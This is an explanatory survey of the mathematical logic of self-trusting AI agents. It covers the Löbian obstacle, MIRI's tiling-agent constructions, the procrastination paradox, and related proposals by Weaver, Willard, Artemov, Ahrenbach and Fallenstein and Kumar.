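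Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that this helps "in a sense", but did not think it addressed the underlying problem. He wrote that MIRI had noticed that the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle reasoning about themselves, and wanted to find out why. It was not holding back a finished arithmetical agent because its researchers were "unwilling to pick a big number". The individual symptoms were often easy to treat, he wrote, and MIRI was using them to look for the cause. The same reviewer had suggested building the agent from modules, so that it could improve some of them as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it didn't help, but he did not explain what went wrong.

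The reviewer's suggestion seems sound as practical advice. The axioms of T+10¹⁰⁰ take hardly any more space to write down than those of T+7, and no machine will ever rewrite itself 10¹⁰⁰ times. But an agent at T+7 approves a successor at T+6 and rejects an exact copy of itself, although anyone willing to run the agent would presumably be willing to run the copy. Starting from a large number keeps this refusal from mattering in practice without showing what the agent has got wrong. That is a shortcoming if one wants to explain how a reasoner can sensibly trust itself, rather than just build a working machine, and Soares was explicit that MIRI wanted the explanation.

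*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still takes the practical attitude. It accepts that the obstacle rules out completely certifying a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that an agent does not need a theory of infinitely many numbers. He calculates from a physicist's estimate of how much information the universe can hold that the universe has at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. A theory about finitely many things can in principle settle every question by going through all the cases, so it is consistent. Gödel's second theorem does not apply to such a theory, because the theory cannot express its own consistency. Hibbard concludes that an agent that reasons about its goals in such a theory can avoid the Löbian obstacle.

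This resembles the fixed limit on proof length, which also removes the problem by making every case checkable. Nothing could carry out a check of this size, and Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to search for proofs and might not find the ones it needs. Hibbard also says that a finite theory can describe only some of the proofs an agent might produce. The parent therefore can't state that everything its successor proves is true, so it can't use line 3, even though we can see from outside that the successor's theory is sound.

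### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered ways of keeping the successor's theory as strong as the parent's. Three of the natural ideas do not work.

The first is to change what the agent has to prove. Call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. In symbols, with ψ(x) for "x is acceptable",

ψ(x) ↔ (x is safe, or □ψ(x)).

The agent may carry out any action that it proves acceptable. When a parent learns that its successor will have proved an action acceptable, the definition lets the parent conclude that the action is acceptable. A chain of such proofs need not end with a proof that the action is safe. The definition makes □ψ(x) → ψ(x) provable for every action x, and by Löb's theorem ψ(x) is then provable for every action. The agent may therefore take any action, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers. The sentence ψ(x) is close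 to Henkin's sentence, which is also provable.

A related idea is to give the agent two rules. Actions in the outside world must provably achieve the goal, and changes to the agent's own program must provably leave it with the same two rules. This avoids the obstacle because the agent no longer has to prove that a change to itself will achieve the goal. However, it requires a sharp line between the agent and the world, and the tiling paper rejects such a line. It is unclear, for example, whether a new processor is part of the agent while the agent is plugging it in. An agent forbidden to change itself in some way could also build a machine outside itself that makes the change.

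The second repair replaces the descending levels with ascending ones. Theory T₀ has axioms stating that T₁ is sound, T₁ has axioms stating that T₂ is sound, and so on forever. A parent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, the theories never run out, and none has an axiom about its own soundness. But the theories differ only in their numbering, so raising every subscript by one would turn a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ into a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁. T₀ can prove this, and it can also prove from its axioms that if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. T₀ can therefore prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T₀ is inconsistent. Weaker axioms can avoid this result, but they have drawbacks.

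The third repair keeps the theory T but loosens the agent's rule. We trust T, so we are happy for the agent to act if T proves that an action is safe, if T proves that T proves it, and so on for any number of layers. This works when the agent knows how many layers there are. But a successor that follows the new rule may prove only that an action is safe at some number of layers, without proving which number. Its parent then learns that T proves "there is such a number". To satisfy its own rule, the parent must infer from this that there is such a number, which again assumes that what T proves is true.

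Weaver (2013) gives a simpler example of the same failure in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, crediting Cameron Freer with this way of putting it. A machine called M may perform an action once it has verified a statement A. It has proved "A, or A is provable". Either way, it ought to act, since if A is provable, then A is true. But M can't tell which of the two it has. It could conclude that A is provable if it could show that A is provable whenever A is true, but truth does not in general imply provability. So M may have neither a proof of A nor a proof that A is provable, and it does nothing.

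Weaver shows that M would go badly wrong if it ignored the word "provable" wherever it occurs. Gödel's theorem can be proved in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then 0 = 1 is provable". Ignoring the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false unless PA is inconsistent. An agent that read its theorems this way would act on false statements even though the theorems themselves were correct.

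### Four things a repair should provide

Weaver describes four situations, mostly adapted from the tiling paper, in which M ought to be able to act but cannot justify doing so. A satisfactory repair should let M justify acting in each of them.

M should be able to rely on another reasoner that uses the same theory, which Weaver calls naturalistic trust. Suppose M builds an assistant to prove theorems, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but can conclude only that A is provable, not A itself. To convince M of A, the assistant has to give it the whole proof to check, even though M knows in advance that the check will succeed.

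M should also be able to rely on itself, which is reflective trust. It may have a short proof that A is provable, and even a program that would write out the proof of A, when that proof is too long for any machine to produce. M then knows that it could prove A given enough time, but can't act on this knowledge. Weaver points out that letting M act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A would be enough for both kinds of trust. This changes what M is permitted to do, and doesn't require T to prove anything new.

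The example of "A, or A is provable" shows that this is not enough and that M also needs disjunctive trust. This means M should be able to act when it has shown that there is some acceptable reason to act, even if it doesn't know which one.

The remaining requirement is reflective coherence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could prove "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable in this theory". PA fails this test with Goodstein sequences. Weaver shows that every consistent theory fails it if the theory contains PA and has axioms a machine can list. Any such theory proves that, for every n, it can prove that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If it passed the test, it would prove that no n encodes such a proof, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

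Weaver still thought it reasonable to want M to act in these cases. If an action requires that A(n) hold for every n, and M has proved that it can prove each A(n), then M has a fully adequate reason to act. Letting M act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A would not be enough here, because M has shown only that each separate case is provable and may be unable to prove the general statement. Weaver concluded that M needs a principled way of deciding which proofs entitle it to act, beyond replacing A with "A is provable".

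## Can a chain of successors keep the same strength of proof?

An agent that starts at T+7 runs out of levels after seven rewrites. The ascending series, in which each theory has axioms stating that the next one is sound, is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper describes two constructions that allow an endless line of successors without contradiction. Herreshoff found the first, which repairs the ascending series, and Benja Fallenstein found the second, in which every agent uses the same theory.

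### Putting a condition on each axiom

The ascending series has a circular definition, since T₀ depends on T₁, which depends on T₂, and so on. Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved at MIRI's December 2013 workshop that a definition of this kind always picks out exactly one sequence of theories, apart from differences in how the axioms are written, so the circularity is not the problem. Stiennon wrote up their proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* and used it to find the sequence in this case. Suppose every theory in the series proves every statement. Then the first half of "if T₁ proves φ, then φ" is true for every φ, so T₀'s axioms imply every φ, and the definition is satisfied. Since only one sequence can satisfy it, the series is inconsistent.

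Herreshoff added a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by a finite check of n. So T₀ proves ψ(0) and therefore the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ proves ψ(1) and therefore the schema for T₂, and so on. A parent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, and the series has no last theory.

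PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n, as with Goodstein's sequences, but it cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. This limit is useful here. The original series failed because T₀ could prove that renumbering a proof in T₀ always gives a proof in T₁. With the condition in place, T₀ cannot rule out that ψ(n) fails at some later n, so it cannot prove that the renumbering always works.

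According to a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, some gap of this kind is unavoidable. A computer can list an endless sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all containing PA, in which each proves the next consistent. But if PA can prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent, then the theories are inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) takes this theorem as its starting point.

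Let F be the statement "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent". Every theory in the sequence proves that the next one is consistent, so every theory proves F. If any of them is consistent, then PA plus F is consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA plus F proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that F is false, so no theory in the sequence is consistent.

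### Why the sequence is consistent, and what it gets wrong

The logician Albert Visser had already constructed a sequence with the same property in 1988. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof, the condition again concerns contradictions in ZF, and the proof that the theories are consistent starts by assuming that ZF is inconsistent.

Suppose, reasoning inside ZF, that the smallest number coding a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF is 1,000. Then ψ(1,000) is false, so the extra axioms of T₁₀₀₀ have no effect and T₁₀₀₀ is just PA. T₉₉₉ is PA plus the soundness of PA, T₉₉₈ is PA plus the soundness of T₉₉₉, and so on down to T₀. ZF can prove that every finite tower of this kind is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

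Now suppose T₀ really is inconsistent. Its proof of a contradiction could be checked in ZF, so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so if T₁ contained a contradiction, T₀ would also prove that T₁ is inconsistent, and T₀ would itself be inconsistent.

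This argument establishes only that the theories are consistent, and they do in fact prove something false. If we add to every Tₙ the statement that ψ holds of every number, PA can prove, for all n at once, that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. By the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, the enlarged theories are then all inconsistent, so each original Tₙ must refute the added statement. This means that every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not code one.

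Like the agent that wrongly believed PA inconsistent, an agent that reasoned this way might wait forever for a program to find a contradiction in set theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present its belief as sensible. The agent has no evidence against set theory and believes it inconsistent only because of the device that lets it build successors.

### A sound version for goals of the form "never"

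At the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid the false theorem by having each theory assert less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA plus a single axiom:

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent is nearly the same as before. Once we know they are consistent, we also know they are sound, because the only axiom added to PA is true.

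Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is never to destroy the world, and a calculation can settle whether the world is intact at any given time. The successor proves in Tₙ₊₁ that, after a certain action, the world will be intact at every time. If this were false, the world would be destroyed at some time, and a calculation would show it. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would also prove the result of that calculation and be inconsistent. The parent can prove in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that the action is safe. The same reasoning works for any goal whose failure would show up in a finite calculation.

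Each theory in the sequence has slightly fewer theorems than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove about itself. Logicians also measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, which roughly reflects how complicated an induction the theory can justify. Fallenstein points out that this ordinal can never rise along the sequence, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, it must eventually stop changing. From that point on, an agent can build any number of successors that are equally strong by this measure. Fallenstein guessed that the ordinal is the same as PA's for every theory in the sequence, but had not had time to check.

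Fallenstein and Soares extended the idea to agents that add up rewards over time. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on, so that the total cannot exceed 1. The claim that a new plan earns at least as much as the fallback compares two infinite sums, which no one can finish calculating. But if the claim is false, a finite calculation can show this. For example, if the new plan has earned 0.5 after three steps, it can earn at most another 1/8, for a total of 0.625, so it is worse than a fallback that earns 0.7 by some step. The claim is therefore equivalent to saying that no such calculation refutes it, and a parent can accept a successor's proof of it.

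No computer can list a sequence of theories in which each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next and all of them prove only true statements. This follows from a result that Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh published in 2021, which shows that no computer can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if one can add to it, without contradiction, any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a calculation can check what follows.

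The proof resembles the argument about F. Suppose such a sequence exists. The claim that every later theory proves the next one 2-consistent is then a true statement of the form "for every theory there is a proof", so the first theory is consistent with it. The first theory also proves that the second is 2-consistent. It is therefore consistent that such a sequence starts from the second theory. The assumption that such a sequence exists thus proves its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem refutes it.

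If every theory in Herreshoff's sequence were sound, every theory would be 2-consistent and would prove the next one 2-consistent. Any such sequence with the full schema must therefore include theories that prove falsehoods, so the false theorem is not specific to using ZF for the condition. Łełyk and Walsh show that sequences of 2-consistent theories exist if their definitions need not be computable. However, an agent has to write its successor's program, so it is hard to see how it could use such a sequence.

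### Parametric polymorphism

Programmers use the term "parametric polymorphism" for code that works in the same way whatever type of data it receives. In Fallenstein's construction, a single theory works in the same way whatever number a certain symbol stands for. The symbol is κ, the Greek letter kappa. The theory Tκ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

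Tκ does not fix the value of κ. If κ is positive, the axiom lets an agent accept any statement that Tκ proves, with κ replaced by κ − 1. If φ is 0 = 1, for example, the axiom gives "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Tκ does not prove that κ > 0.

To show that Tκ is sound, we check that its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the condition "κ > 0" fails, so every new axiom is automatically true.
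2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Everything that follows from them is then true when κ is n, so if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true.
3. Now let κ be n + 1. The axiom requires that if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1), which is φ(n). Step 2 established this, so the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

By induction, everything that Tκ proves is true for every value of κ.

An agent that uses Tκ acts only after proving that the action will be safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor with the same theory and rule, and can check directly that the one step of building it is harmless. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. If κ is positive, the successor will either do nothing, which is harmless, or act after proving in Tκ that its action is safe for κ steps. The axiom lets the parent infer from such a proof that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps,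 starting one step from now. Adding the building step gives κ safe steps, which is what the parent had to prove.

The successor can use the same proof to approve its own successor. If we let κ be 3 when we interpret the parent's proof, the responsibility for the three steps divides up as follows:

| Agent | Value of κ | Steps its proof covers | Step it checks directly | Steps it leaves to its successor |
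|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Successor | 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Successor's successor | 1 | 3 | 3 | none |

All three agents use the same theory and the same proof. The falling values of κ appear only when we work out from outside why the parent's conclusion is true. If we had chosen a million instead of 3, the table would have had a million rows, so the line of agents is safe for any number of steps.

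The agents cannot draw that conclusion themselves. A proof about an unspecified number establishes the result for every number only if no axioms make assumptions about that number, and Tκ has axioms about κ. Each agent can prove only that its actions are safe for κ steps, without knowing how many steps that is.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were not satisfied with this as an account of rational belief either. κ does not refer to anything in the agent's world, and they could not say what a rational agent would mean by it. A designer wants an agent that tries to keep the world safe, not one that tries to do so for a number of steps that nobody has chosen.

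### The procrastination paradox

So far, the aim has been to let an agent rely on its successor as much as possible. Yudkowsky's 2013 note *The Procrastination Paradox* showed how an agent can rely on its successor too much.

Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button at some time, and it does not matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program. Fallenstein and Soares describe how it might reason:

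1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait again.
3. What I prove is true, so in both cases the button will get pressed.
4. It is therefore fine not to press the button now.

The agent waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again, and the button is never pressed.

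The mistake is in line 3, which makes the same assumption the parent needed to approve its successor in the two-register example. Fallenstein and Soares put the paradox into their formal model by making "press the button" the fallback policy. If the agent's theory proved its own soundness schema, the agent could prove that waiting is as good as pressing. If the theory is ZFC, Löb's theorem blocks the proof and the agent presses the button. They concluded that the Löbian obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

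Löb's theorem already shows that a theory with its own soundness schema is inconsistent. The paradox also applies to a line of agents with different, consistent theories, because the argument requires only that each agent accept the conclusions of the next one. Fallenstein found that it applies to a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, too.

An agent can reasonably put off pressing the button as long as it can't do so forever. If it had to press the button by step 100, it could wait 99 times, because its last version would have no later version to rely on and would press it. Similarly, an agent that starts at T+7 and moves down a level with each rewrite can wait seven times, but at the bottom level it can no longer justify waiting. The limited number of levels, which looked like a defect, therefore guarantees that some version of the agent presses the button.

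Herreshoff's sequence has no bottom level, and it is subject to the paradox. Each Tₙ contains the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so every agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, and none of them presses it. The false theorem about ZF explains why this does not produce a contradiction. Each theory proves that ψ fails at some number, where the agent would have only PA and no reason to wait. No such number exists, so every agent keeps waiting.

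A sound theory cannot lead to this outcome. Each agent waits only after proving that the button will be pressed, so if they all waited, they would all have proved something false. Fallenstein's consistency version escapes the paradox because no finite calculation can reveal that the button is never pressed, so knowing that the successor's theory is consistent does not justify waiting. The discounted rewards of Fallenstein and Soares cannot represent the goal, since they make a very late press worth almost nothing.

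In parametric polymorphism, the agent can wait only if it proves that the button will then get pressed within κ steps. The argument for waiting works if κ is positive, but the agent can't rule out κ = 0, which would leave no time for anyone to press the button. The proof therefore fails, and the agent presses the button. When the goal was to avoid disaster, the case κ = 0 was not a problem, because no disaster can happen in zero steps.

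### How the constructions compare

Judged against the aims of the tiling programme, the three constructions have different weaknesses:

| | Herreshoff's sequence | Fallenstein's consistency version | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor's theory | The next in the sequence | The next in the sequence | The same as the parent's |
| Proves only true statements | No | Yes, if ZF is consistent | Yes, whatever κ stands for |
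| Goals it can handle | Any that arithmetic can express | Those of the form "never" | Those that can be stated for κ steps |
| Can approve an exact copy | No | No | Yes |
| The button | Never pressed | Pressed | Pressed |

All three satisfy the Vingean principle but fail the requirement of reflective coherence, as Weaver showed that every consistent theory of this sort must.

Two of the constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but MIRI wanted more from a solution. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after one of MIRI's summer workshops, acknowledges that the existing solutions solve the example problems and that nobody had explained clearly enough why they were unsatisfactory. It proposes three further tests.

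In the first, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computing. It sees a copy of itself make the same decision in the same situation, and it knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe. Agents that use either sequence can't save time by relying on the copy, although it seems they should be able to, because their theories support conclusions about the next theory and not about their own. Parametric polymorphism fails because the copy's proof covers κ steps and the agent can accept only κ − 1 of them. When a parent relies on a successor, the step that passes between them makes up the difference, but here no time has passed.

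One commenter argued that an agent should fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take a certain action. The agent might infer that it will prove the action safe, and so take it, whatever the action is. On this view, some particular agent must always have done the checking. The post's author responded by requiring the copy to have reached its decision without imitating anyone, or at least requiring the chain of imitation to end with an agent that decided without imitating.

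The second test is whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. An agent that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but because of the Löbian obstacle it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. Most of the designs considered up to then also failed this test.

In the third test, an agent examines its own program and asks whether it is safe to keep running it. An agent that uses either sequence cannot prove that it is, so it has to replace itself with a successor every time it checks. An agent that uses parametric polymorphism can approve its own program unchanged. Yudkowsky thought this met the letter of the test but not its spirit, since the agent can rely on its later self only because that self is later in time. In his view, the agent still wants to change its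 successor, but only in the way that time will change it anyway.

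## Do other logics or working theorem provers remove the obstacle?

Löb's proof uses a sentence about its own provability, three conditions on provability, and enough arithmetic to establish them. MIRI's constructions kept all of this and changed what one agent's theory asserts about the next. Other researchers have weakened the arithmetic, dropped one of the conditions, or changed what the agent has to prove before it acts.

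### Theories that prove their own consistency

The American logician Dan Willard weakened arithmetic to construct consistent theories that prove their own consistency. PA proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's theories cannot prove this for products, and some cannot prove it for sums either. They take subtraction and division as basic, since these never produce a larger number, and treat "x times y is z" as a relation between three given numbers. They can still prove individual multiplication facts, such as 2 × 6 = 12.

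This matters because of the condition that PA proves □φ → □□φ. To meet it, a theory must turn any proof of φ into a proof that φ has a proof, and the new proof has a far larger code number. PA can show that this number exists because repeated multiplication quickly produces very large numbers. Squaring 2 ten times gives a number with 309 digits, while doubling it ten times gives only 2,048. Roughly, a theory that cannot prove that products exist cannot prove that the larger code numbers exist, so the usual argument for Gödel's and Löb's theorems fails inside it.

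The exemption is narrow. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) cites work on how far theories with addition alone can verify their own consistency, and on a version of Gödel's second theorem that applies to such theories. The consistency statements of two of his exempt theories cover only proofs by semantic tableaux, a method that looks for contradictions by splitting statements into cases. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that both theories lose their exemption if we add the assumption that whole-number multiplication always has a result. His approach can, however, accommodate an idealised form of floating-point multiplication, the approximate kind that computers use.

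An agent with such a theory could not prove that a program for multiplying whole numbers always finishes, which is a serious limitation for an agent that has to reason about programs. In return, it would gain only a proof of the theory's consistency. In Fallenstein's consistency version, the parent could infer that the successor was safe from the consistency of the successor's theory, because that theory could reproduce any calculation that revealed a failure. A theory that cannot show that large numbers exist may be unable to prove that such calculations can always be reproduced.

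Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA, unchanged, already proves its own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he objects that the usual formula for consistency, which covers all numbers at once, is too strong. PA's axioms also hold in non-standard models, which contain "infinite" elements besides the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, one of the infinite elements counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no actual proof. Artemov therefore reads consistency as an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

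To prove a series of statements, he requires a selector, which is a program that takes any number n and writes out a PA proof of the nth statement, and a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds. PA has no formula that defines truth for all its sentences, but it has one for the sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, and his selector for consistency uses these formulas. Given a derivation, the selector finds a level that covers every sentence in it and proves line by line that they are all true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1, which is false.

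More complicated derivations require truth formulas of higher levels, and the selector needs more and more of PA's axioms to handle them. This is unavoidable because a selector whose proofs all used the same finite set of axioms would yield an ordinary proof of the usual consistency formula, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Artemov circulated an early version of the argument in 2019. Timothy Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, thought that "this kind of thing has been known for a long time". Another post, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, called Artemov's notion very weak and compared it to one from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. Rosser counted a proof only if no earlier proof establishes the opposite, and many theories can prove that they are consistent in this sense. Artemov also regards Rosser's notion as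 a trick, and he rejects selectors that work by a similar trick, such as one that checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if it does, uses the contradiction to prove whatever is wanted.

A theorem in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows how little a selector proof establishes. PA has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is PA itself, PA proves this trivially, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency. But it has no selector proof that PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent. Gadsby takes no side on Artemov's reading.

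Artemov's result does not let the parent approve its successor, whether or not one accepts his definition of consistency. He writes that it removes a supposed barrier to AI that verifies itself, but a selector deals with derivations one at a time. In the two-register example, the parent has to know, before its successor has found any proof, that no number codes a proof that 3 and 5 pay $20. A selector could show this for any particular number. To conclude that it holds for every number, the parent would have to go from the individual cases to the general statement, which PA could not do with Goodstein's sequences. Artemov states explicitly that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

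### Acting on what is assertible or known

Weaver adds a new term, "assertible", to arithmetic to settle which proofs entitle his machine M to act. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms let us infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The reverse inference is less harmless than it looks, because adopting it as a general axiom would mean accepting every justification, including those that rely on the axiom itself.

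He also gives up the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, for statements about assertibility. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not assertible". If it were true, it would be assertible, by the permitted step, which contradicts it. So it is false, and its falsity is assertible. In ordinary logic, we could cancel the double negation in "it is false that the sentence is not assertible" and conclude that the sentence is assertible. A contradiction would then be assertible. Without excluded middle, we can't cancel the double negation, so this argument doesn't reach the contradiction.

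The enlarged theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns "if A is provable, then A", not "if A is provable, then A is assertible". Weaver then lets M act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A.

This deals with all four of his situations. If M's assistant reports a proof of A, or M learns that it could prove A itself, M can conclude that A is assertible and act. If M has proved "A, or A is provable", A is assertible in either case. If M has proved that every A(n) is provable, every A(n) is assertible, and from this one of the axioms gives "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". M can therefore act on the general statement about Goodstein's sequences without being able to prove it.

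Weaver also proves that this permission is safe, in the sense that if the original arithmetic is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. But the proof is given outside the theory and assumes the soundness that M cannot establish. If we start instead from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. M is trustworthy because its designer chose a sound theory and gave it a suitable rule for acting on its theorems.

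Building a successor that acts is harder than accepting an assistant's proof, because M has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second machine think but not act, which makes it an assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite.

For the case where successors must be able to act, Weaver gives each agent a number (κ₁ for the first, κ₂ for the second and so on), with each number smaller than the one before. An agent may act once it proves that its action makes the goal assertible to that many degrees. "Assertible to two degrees" means "it is assertible that it is assertible". The second agent will act only if it proves that the goal is assertible to κ₂ degrees. The first agent knows that whatever the second proves is assertible, and this adds the one degree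 needed to reach κ₁. The first agent may therefore build the second, which may build a third by the same argument.

Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, so the κs cannot all be ordinary. The theory is still consistent, because any finite part of it contains only finitely many κs. But Weaver calls it "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution. His safety result applies only when the number of degrees is ordinary. Nothing in the argument seems to stop every agent from building the next one and leaving the goal to it, so the construction appears to bring back the procrastination paradox.

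*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) drops the condition □φ → □□φ from the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. The condition is called positive introspection, and it means that if you know something, you know that you know it. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever you know is true. If the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies and the agent knows every statement, including 0 = 1. The standard logic of belief has a similar problem, because it requires that the agent never believe a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then shows that the agent does believe one.

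Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the weaker principle that if an agent believes a statement, it does not also believe that it fails to know that statement. He thinks this suits realistic agents, who often do not know whether they know something.

Unfortunately, this does not save knowledge from paradox. Take the sentence "I do not know this sentence", and suppose the agent knows it. Whatever the agent knows is true, so the agent does not know it, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore does not know the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so we have proved it. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent does know the sentence, and we have a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox of the knower in 1960, and it does not depend on positive introspection. The models Ahrenbach uses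 to show that Löb's theorem fails in his logics contain no such sentence, although he insists that an agent with human abilities must be able to consider one.

The argument does not affect his version of belief, because beliefs need not be true. For the same reason, a parent could not infer from its successor's belief that an action was safe that it really was. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA cannot drop positive introspection, because PA proves it.

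### A reflection principle in working software

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented one of MIRI's ideas in HOL4, a working theorem prover. HOL4 checks proofs written in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which one can define most of mathematics. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) distinguishes outer HOL, the logic HOL4 uses to prove theorems, from inner HOL, a description of the same logic about which theorems can be proved in outer HOL.

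Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model of its axioms. However, a theorem of inner HOL is about symbols, and an agent needs a conclusion about the world. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement, builds a model, and proves that the statement's symbols mean the same in that model as they do in outer HOL. The result is a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The program can produce such a theorem for almost any φ, including false ones.

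This keeps every premise of Löb's theorem. Outer HOL needs the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which inner HOL's proofs cannot use. Outer HOL is therefore stronger than inner HOL, as T+1 is stronger than T.

Suppose an operating system can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. One level of extra strength is enough if every update must leave the installer and its proof checker unchanged, because the designer then needs the reflection principle only once, to show that the checker's conclusions are true. If an update may also change the installer, each version needs such a principle for the next.

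Model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism, allows this. Write C(t) for "there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last", and Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Fallenstein and Kumar's principle is:

If inner HOL proves "for all t, C(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Suppose the current version must be safe for t + 1 updates and may assume C(t + 1). It installs v only after receiving the proof described in the principle. The principle then implies that v is safe for the remaining t updates. Version v can require the same kind of proof from its own replacement, because each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover. Relying on the first version for any number of updates means accepting C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this is consistent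 by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity.

The automation took about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. For example, the type that represents the universe of sets cannot appear in the statement φ, because the program cannot fit a copy of that universe inside itself.

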